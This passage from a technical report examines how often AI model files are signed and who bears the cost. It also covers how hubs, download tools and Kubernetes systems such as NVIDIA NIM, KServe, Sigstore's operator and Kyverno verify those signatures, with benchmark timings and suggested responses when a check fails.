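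This count makes signing look more common than it was, because a repository could qualify with very few signed commits. The later four-registry study counted commits instead of repositories and found that contributors had signed 0.1 percent of commits on Hugging Face in 2023. There appears to be no newer figure, although the site now has nearly fifty times as many models as in August 2022. The old percentages show that commit signing was very rare, but they don't measure how many publishers now sign whole models.

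Commit signing is much more common in ordinary software, although much of it is automatic. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits and found valid signatures on 33 percent. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Without these commits and those by automated accounts, the share fell to just under 10 percent. The excluded commits carried about 87 percent of all the valid signatures in the sample.

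*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) covers far more projects, with 5.87 billion commits, of which 17.6 percent are signed. That figure probably includes many automatic signatures too. Only 0.02 percent of the signatures belong to the category that includes Sigstore, so very few people who sign software use the newer method for their commits.

These rates don't predict how often models will be signed, since software developers make small changes constantly, while model publishers may upload a release only once. But the GitHub figures suggest that a hub could greatly increase signing by doing it for people.

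A new count of signed models should be fairly easy, because hubs publish the file names in each public repository. Researchers could search for names such as model.sig and result.sigstore, then check the signatures they found. They would miss publishers who chose another name or kept the signature on a different site. There is no central list of developers who sign, so for any other developer's model, users have to look for a signature file in the release and a statement from the developer about which signer to expect.

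### Who pays and who benefits

Computing time is a small part of the cost of signing, and publishers can use Sigstore's public service without buying a certificate. Staff time is a larger cost, because someone has to choose the signing account or key, protect it, tell users which signer to expect, and sign again after every correction to a signed file. Publishers may also have to help users whose checks fail for harmless reasons, such as an incomplete download.

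Most of the benefit of signing a model goes to people other than the signer. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model usually isn't the team that deploys it. Pearcy says signing helps end users, compliance staff, and the developers who build or run AI systems. All of these are recipients, except developers who train their own models. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, which helped create OMS and sells model-scanning tools, so the company has reasons to present the benefits favorably.

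Signing gives a publisher some protection against impostors, but only if users check signatures. A signature on OpenAI's real Privacy Filter wouldn't have helped anyone who downloaded the fake one without looking for a signature.

Companies with paying customers have a more immediate reason to sign than an unpaid researcher releasing a small model, because those customers may have security departments that ask where software came from. NVIDIA describes model signing as a key component of NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its subscription software, and IBM advertises signed models to businesses.

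Signing is also unlikely to bring that researcher more downloads. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use models from Hugging Face and found that popularity helped them choose a model more than any other ordinary software quality did. Some participants preferred models from big technology companies because they trusted the companies' data and found the models easy to adapt. The sample is small and the interviews predate OMS, but there is little reason to think that users now reject a popular model because it is unsigned.

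Better tools could make signing almost effortless. Google (2025) planned to build signing into training software and hubs' upload tools. A researcher would save a model as usual, and the training software would sign it. This would help publishers who see no reason to spend an afternoon setting up signing. They would still need to protect the signing account and tell users to expect a signature.

### What a hub could require

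A hub can change these incentives because every publisher on it has to use its upload system. Sigstore suggests that hubs check signatures when a model arrives, sign models that have none, and show the result on the model's page. Hubs could also set stricter rules for some publishers:

| Rule | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check each signature on upload and show the signer's name | Publishers find mistakes early, and users see who signed | Many models would stay unsigned |
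| Sign each upload with the publisher's hub account | Nearly every new model gets a signature | Someone who steals the account can sign too |
| Reject unsigned updates from publishers who have signed before | A thief needs more than the upload password | Publishers who lose their key need a safe way back |
| Require large organizations to sign outside the hub | Users can check a release without trusting the hub | Organizations have to manage a signing identity |

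The first rule would require very little work from a hub. Hugging Face already has a SHA-256 digest for each large file, and OMS also uses SHA-256 by default. The hub could compare the digests without rereading the weights, unless the publisher had chosen another hash function or divided the files into slices.

Automatic signing by the hub would probably raise the number of signed models most, judging by GitHub. These signatures would be only as reliable as the hub's control over its accounts. Jiang and colleagues found that any member with write permission in a Hugging Face organization could change all of its models. Hugging Face has since introduced finer access controls for organizations. If an organization doesn't use them, an automatic signature could show that a change came from one of its members, but not that the member was supposed to work on that model.

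The third rule would work best if the signing key or account were separate from the upload account. The hub could let a publisher replace a lost key after a waiting period, with a notice to existing users, so that a thief couldn't replace the key unnoticed.

A hub could require independent signing identities only from organizations whose models have many downloads, since these organizations attract the most impostors and usually have staff to manage one. It would be unreasonable to require the same of every student and hobbyist. The hub would first have to verify the organizations' identities, and in the 2022 data only 3.19 percent of organizations had gone through Hugging Face's verification.

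Maven Central's experience suggests that large publishers would sign their models if a hub required it. But hubs compete for models, and a developer that dislikes the rule could release its next model elsewhere. A hub could reduce that risk by starting with the automatic signatures and giving large publishers a year's notice before requiring their own.

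## Which loaders and deployment systems check signatures?

Most people who want to check a model's signature still have to do it themselves. In October 2023, Google wanted machine-learning frameworks to check signatures in the functions that load models. Nearly three years later, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that companies such as NVIDIA were signing models, but enforcing those signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Some newer tools for company servers can check signatures automatically once an administrator sets them up.

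### From the hub to the GPU

Suppose a company runs my-model on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of computers, called a cluster. Kubernetes packs programs into containers and starts them in small groups called pods. On the way from the hub to a GPU, the model passes several points where software could check it:

| Point | What a signature check there can catch | What can still change afterwards |
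|---|---|---|
| Download | Files altered on the hub, on a mirror or in transit | The copy on disk |
| Local cache | Stored files altered since the download | The same files, before a program loads them |
| Cluster admission, when Kubernetes accepts or refuses a new pod | A model image with no signature or the wrong signer | Anything the pod downloads later, and files on the server's disk |
| Container start | Files altered on the disk that the pod will use | The same files, before loading or before a restart |
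| Loading into the GPU | Weights altered at any earlier point | Weights in GPU memory, and files that stay outside it |

A signature check covers files only as they are when the verifying software reads them. If the company checks my-model at 9:00 and an intruder changes the chat template at 9:05, a server that loads the model at 9:10 will use the altered template. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

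The company can shorten the gap between checking and loading the files by checking them later, or it can make them read-only after the check. It can close most of the gap by reading each file once, then hashing and loading the same bytes. Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's GPU-based system, comes close to this, but only for the weights.

Checking late can also waste time, because the company may download 140 GB before it learns that the model is bad. Checking the signature early and the files later would avoid most of that waste.

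### Download clients and local caches

In its guide to the download command, Hugging Face doesn't describe an option for checking a publisher's signature. Users can download model.sig with the other files, then check it with the model-signing library.

That second step can fail for a harmless reason. When a user downloads a model to a chosen folder, Hugging Face's software adds a hidden subfolder, .cache/huggingface, containing metadata files about the download. The publisher didn't sign those files, so a strict OMS check should report them as extra unless the user excludes the subfolder.

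By default, downloads go to a shared cache, where each model's folder contains only links. Hugging Face's *Understand caching* explains that the software names each stored file after the file's hash. If two versions of a model have the same weights, the computer stores them only once. A user can also quickly check a weight file for damage by hashing it and comparing the result with its name. An intruder could defeat this check by renaming the altered file and changing the link.

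Several programs use the same cache. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists Transformers, a popular Python library for loading models, and vLLM, which serves models to many users at once. Recent versions of llama.cpp use it too. A single check on the cache can therefore protect all three programs from an altered file that could otherwise affect them all.

Hugging Face's "hf cache verify" command compares local files with a revision on the hub. It can find a corrupted download or a file that somebody changed locally. But it doesn't check the publisher's signature, so if an attacker has replaced the model on the hub, a copy of the attacker's files will match.

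The command also has separate options to make it fail if files are missing or if there are extra files. Without the second option, the command would apparently still succeed if somebody added a Python file to the model's folder. OMS rejects extra files by default.

Users of Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama (another program for running models on personal computers) shouldn't assume that the software checks a publisher's signature unless its documentation says it does. A successful load shows only that the software could read the files.

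### NVIDIA NIM's two checks

NVIDIA NIM packages a model server in a container that downloads suitable model files when it starts. NVIDIA says NIM automatically checks the downloaded files against checksums. Checking NVIDIA's signature on the model is a separate step that the customer does by hand.

The customer first has to find out which files the container uses. NIM offers several "profiles" of a model for different hardware, each with a 64-character identifier. The customer looks up the active profile in the startup log, then searches a list inside the container for the matching version in NVIDIA's catalog. The customer then downloads and checks that version like any other model in the catalog.

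Following these instructions, the customer downloads and checks a new copy of the model, but the running container has its own copy. A successful check shows that the catalog currently offers files signed by NVIDIA, but doesn't directly show that the container loaded the same files. The automatic checksums may confirm that it did, though NVIDIA doesn't explain where NIM gets the expected values. A cautious customer could compare the digests of the two copies or run the signature check on the files the container will use.

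NVIDIA's example also uses the container tag "latest", which can later point to a different container. The new container may list another version of the model, so the customer would have to repeat the whole procedure. Specifying the container by its digest would avoid unexpected changes.

Checksums catch accidents such as incomplete downloads without any work from the customer, and most customers probably never need more. But a customer who wants every server to refuse an unsigned model has to write a script that runs the manual verification steps and stops the server if they fail. The script can be short because the tool exits with an error code after a mismatch.

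### How KServe delivers models

KServe is an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. A user gives it the address of a model, such as a folder in cloud storage or a repository on Hugging Face. Before the model server starts, a program called the storage initializer downloads the files to a disk the pod can use. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, points out that nothing verifies these files. If someone has changed the files at the address, the server runs the changed model.

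KServe can also deliver a model as a container image from a registry. In an older method, a second container called a sidecar holds the model and stays running next to the server. In a newer method, which Kliukovkin wrote and KServe has adopted, Kubernetes mounts the image directly as a read-only disk. Both methods keep the model on the server's disk so that later pods can reuse it.

Kliukovkin compared the three on one rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a fairly slow disk. The test models were 2, 14 and 140 GB, about the sizes of language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each consisted of a tiny working model padded with random data. The registry and the storage service ran on the same machine, so internet speed didn't affect the results. These are the median times until the model gave its first answer:

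| Delivery method | 14 GB, first start | 14 GB, later start | 140 GB, first start | 140 GB, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image mounted by Kubernetes | 443 s | 11 s | 4,586 s | 12 s |
| Image in a sidecar | 363 s | 15 s | 4,603 s | 16 s |
| Download from storage | 138 s | 128 s | 2,319 s | 2,442 s |

An image takes longer the first time because Kubernetes's software writes it to disk and then unpacks it in a second location. Later starts are fast because the files are already there. The ordinary download isn't cached, so adding a copy of the largest model takes about 41 minutes every time.

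The absolute times mostly reflect the disk, which could move only about 131 MB per second. The padding was also never loaded onto a GPU, so a real language model would take longer to load. The large difference between reusing files and downloading them again should still appear on most systems.

The 12-second start is also less secure. At 131 MB per second, reading 140 GB takes about 18 minutes, so these later starts can't have included a new hash of the whole model. If an intruder with control of the server had changed the stored weights after the first start, the later pods would presumably have used the changed weights. A company that wants fast starts must either trust the server's disk or use much faster storage so it can recheck the weights each time.

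### What checking a download costs

Kliukovkin also measured the cost of hashing a model with SHA-256. One version of the test hashed the data as it arrived, and another downloaded everything and then read it again:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download took no measurable extra time, because one processor core could hash the data much faster than it arrived. Hashing the largest model afterwards added 53 percent, or almost 20 minutes, since the disk had to read all the files again. The 14 GB model still fitted in memory, so hashing it afterwards took little time.

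The 53 percent penalty depends on the hardware and would be smaller for a company with a fast disk and a slow internet connection. Hashing during the download is the better choice either way. Kliukovkin didn't measure the signature check itself, including any contact with Sigstore's servers.

### The proposal for KServe

As of July 2026, KServe itself didn't verify OMS signatures. Its developers were still reviewing Kliukovkin's proposal to have the storage initializer check each model's signature before the server starts. The initializer already decrypts confidential models and handles every file that KServe downloads from storage.

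Under the proposal, a user could specify an expected digest, an expected signer, or both. Since a model is a directory, the user would pin the digest of its manifest rather than of a single file. This would also work for unsigned models, although a digest doesn't show who published a model.

Checking only for the expected signer doesn't stop an attacker from substituting another model signed by the same account. Suppose Ana's company signs a customer-service model and an experimental model with one account. An attacker who controls the storage could swap them, and the signature check would still succeed. Kliukovkin therefore wants the user to also specify the model's name and, where available, its version. This would work only if publishers put distinct names in their signed statements. The name in an OMS statement can be just "my-model", which would be the same for versions 1.0 and 1.1.

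The design also leaves the verified files on a disk that all containers in the pod can reach. KServe gives the model server read-only access, but a malicious container in the pod might still be able to change the files. If only the model server crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the storage initializer again, so the server would load whatever is on the disk.

Kliukovkin designed both the new delivery method and the proposed check, so he has an interest in showing that they work well. He has published the test software and raw data, so others can repeat the measurements. The case for checking in the storage initializer doesn't depend much on the timings, because it is the only part of KServe that all of these downloads pass through.

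### The model-validation operator

Sigstore's model-validation operator adds a signature check to pods on any Kubernetes cluster, whether or not the company uses KServe. An operator, in Kubernetes, is a program that manages other software on the cluster. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the process. For my-model it would go like this:

1. Ana signs the model, and the company copies the files and model.sig to a disk on its cluster.
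2. An administrator installs the operator and creates a set of rules. These give the location of the model and its signature, Ana's expected identity and her login provider.
3. A developer adds a label to the description of the pod that will run the model.
4. When Kubernetes receives the request for that pod, the operator notices the label and inserts an extra container into the pod.
5. The extra container, called an init container, has to finish before the main program can start. It runs the model-signing library on the files.
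6. If the check succeeds, the model server starts. If it fails, the init container stops with an error and the server never starts.

Developers don't have to change the model server, which is a major advantage over building the check into every loader. But if a developer forgets the label, the signature isn't checked. Adding the label to a running pod doesn't help, because the operator acts only when Kubernetes creates a pod. An administrator who wants to enforce signing therefore needs a second rule that blocks model servers without the label.

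The operator also checks only the location specified in its rules. If the main program downloads another model from Hugging Face after it starts, the operator doesn't check that model. Kliukovkin similarly criticizes the operator for having no information about KServe's downloads and being unable to compare a model with a pinned digest.

Red Hat sells a version of the operator for OpenShift, its edition of Kubernetes. In this version, the pod's label specifies which set of rules to apply. Red Hat's *Administration Guide* also shows an option to repeat the check at a set interval, ten minutes in the example.

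Repeated checks can detect changes made to files after the server starts. The server has normally loaded its weights by then, so the checks protect the next restart more than the current session. Rereading a large model may also take longer than the interval between checks. On Kliukovkin's test machine, rereading 140 GB took almost 20 minutes, twice the interval in Red Hat's example. Red Hat doesn't explain in the guide whether a failed repeat check stops the server or only reports the problem.

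A more serious weakness in Red Hat's setup is that the guide has administrators copy the model, the signature and the file of trusted Sigstore keys to the same storage. An attacker who can write to that storage might replace all three and make the new key file accept certificates from their own copy of Fulcio. The check could then succeed for a malicious model that appears to come from Ana. Storing the key file where people who upload models can't change it would prevent this.

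Neither version is ready for companies that need dependable enforcement. Sigstore introduced its operator as an early proof of concept with alpha status. In August 2026, Red Hat still labeled its version a "Tech Preview" (*RHSA 2026:50911*, 2026). Such features may be incomplete, and Red Hat doesn't recommend them for production (*Chapter 2. Technology previews*).

### Policies for signed model images

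If a company stores its models as container images, Kubernetes can refuse an unsigned one before downloading any weights. The request for a new pod names each image it will use. A policy engine, a program that checks these requests against the company's rules, looks up each image's signature and tells Kubernetes whether to accept the pod. The model-validation operator checks signatures later. In *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models*, a developer with the username font calls its approach more "asynchronous" because Kubernetes first accepts the pod, which then fails to start if the check fails.

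Kyverno, a widely used policy engine, automatically finds the images named in a pod's description, according to its *ImageValidatingPolicy*. Kliukovkin reported that policy engines were designed for images that contain programs, so they needed extra configuration to find models that Kubernetes mounts as disks.

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, shows that Kyverno can check such models. He built a test cluster with no connection to the internet and required every model image to meet four conditions:

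- It comes from the cluster's own registry, and the request specifies its exact digest.
- It has a signature made with the cluster operator's key.
- It has a bill of materials, a list describing the model and its parts, signed with the same key.
- The bill of materials gives the model's license as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Mikhalev tests the rules every day and after each change with seven pods, only one of which Kyverno should accept. In the October 2026 run he describes, Kyverno accepted the signed model and refused models that were unsigned, signed by a stranger or missing a bill of materials. It also refused a model with a valid signature from the right key because its license was GPL version 3, which the site doesn't allow. The signed bill of materials let the company enforce this license rule, which a signature on the weights alone could not do, but Kyverno could not verify that the stated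 license was correct.

Requiring an exact digest is important because a tag such as "latest" can be moved to a different image. If the policy engine checked a tag at 9:00 and the server downloaded it at 9:05, the server might get a different model from the one checked. With a digest, the server either gets the image that the policy engine approved or reports an error.

A policy engine can't check the signature of a model that the pod downloads from ordinary storage. Kyverno would receive the storage address in the request but not the files. Even if it checked the files when it approved the pod, somebody could replace them before the download. The check has to run during or after the download, as in the KServe proposal.

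Signature checking is also more mature for container images than for models. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Introduction* lists the policy controller for container images as generally available in version 1.4 of the company's signing product, and the tools for signing and verifying models as still in preview. A company that needs enforcement soon may therefore find it easier to package its models as images.

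Mikhalev's bad models were test cases, and so was the altered Granite model that Red Hat used to try the signing library in 2025. These tests show that the software can reject bad files, but not that it has stopped a real attack.

### What should happen when a check fails?

If a signature check fails, a system can refuse to run the model, run it with a warning, or only record the result. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe would offer the first two as modes called "enforce" and "warn".

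In enforce mode, the server would not start after any failure in the signature check, including a missing signature file, a crash in the checking software or a failure to reach the trusted keys. An attacker who controls the storage can easily delete model.sig, so a system that accepts missing signatures would give almost no protection.

With strict enforcement, the same attacker could cause an outage by damaging one file, which would stop new servers from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this as the right tradeoff. An outage is usually easier to notice and repair than a malicious model that has been serving customers for months, and companies can reduce the harm from an outage by keeping a verified backup in separate storage.

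Red Hat's example configuration makes Kubernetes refuse new pods when it can't reach the policy controller that checks signatures. But the controller checks only the sections of the cluster that an administrator has labeled, so a missing label can leave a whole team's software unchecked.

In warn mode, KServe would start the server and report the failure to administrators. Kliukovkin calls this a temporary step for companies that already run many models, and says it doesn't guarantee that a model is unaltered. It would mainly show what enforcement would break. A company could collect warnings for a few weeks, fix harmless problems such as extra files, and then turn on enforcement for one team at a time. Kliukovkin would let only cluster administrators make exceptions, so that a team in a hurry couldn't turn the check off.

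If a company logs the signer and digest each time a model starts, it can quickly find every server affected by a stolen key or a newly discovered backdoor. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that letting recipients set their own trust rules makes it easier to respond to such compromises. The company can remove a signer from its accepted list without waiting for the publisher or the hub. It would still have to restart the affected servers, because a rule applied at startup doesn't stop a model that is already running.

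Unsigned models are the hardest case, because a company that refused all of them would lose access to most of what is on the hubs. Accepting them automatically would be worse, since an attacker could remove the signature from any signed model. A workable set of rules might be:

| Result of the check | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from an expected signer | Run the model |
| Altered files or an unexpected signer | Refuse |
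| No signature, from a publisher that normally signs | Refuse and investigate |
| No signature, from a publisher that doesn't sign | Run only files that the company has reviewed and approved |
| The checking software or its keys are unavailable | Refuse new starts and alert an administrator |

In the fourth case, the company can sign the model with its own key. A security team downloads an exact revision, scans and tests it, then signs the approved files. The company's servers then need only one trust anchor for all models, however many publishers it uses. Mikhalev's cluster works on this principle, accepting only its operators' key. Debian similarly protects its users by signing an archive of other people's programs.

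The company's signature can't show that the original download was genuine. If an attacker had already replaced the model on the hub, the security team might approve the malicious copy, especially if it contained a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss. A publisher's signature would help the team detect the replacement. After approval, the company's own signature protects the model against later changes equally well whether or not the publisher signed it, so companies can start enforcing signature checks before every publisher signs its models.
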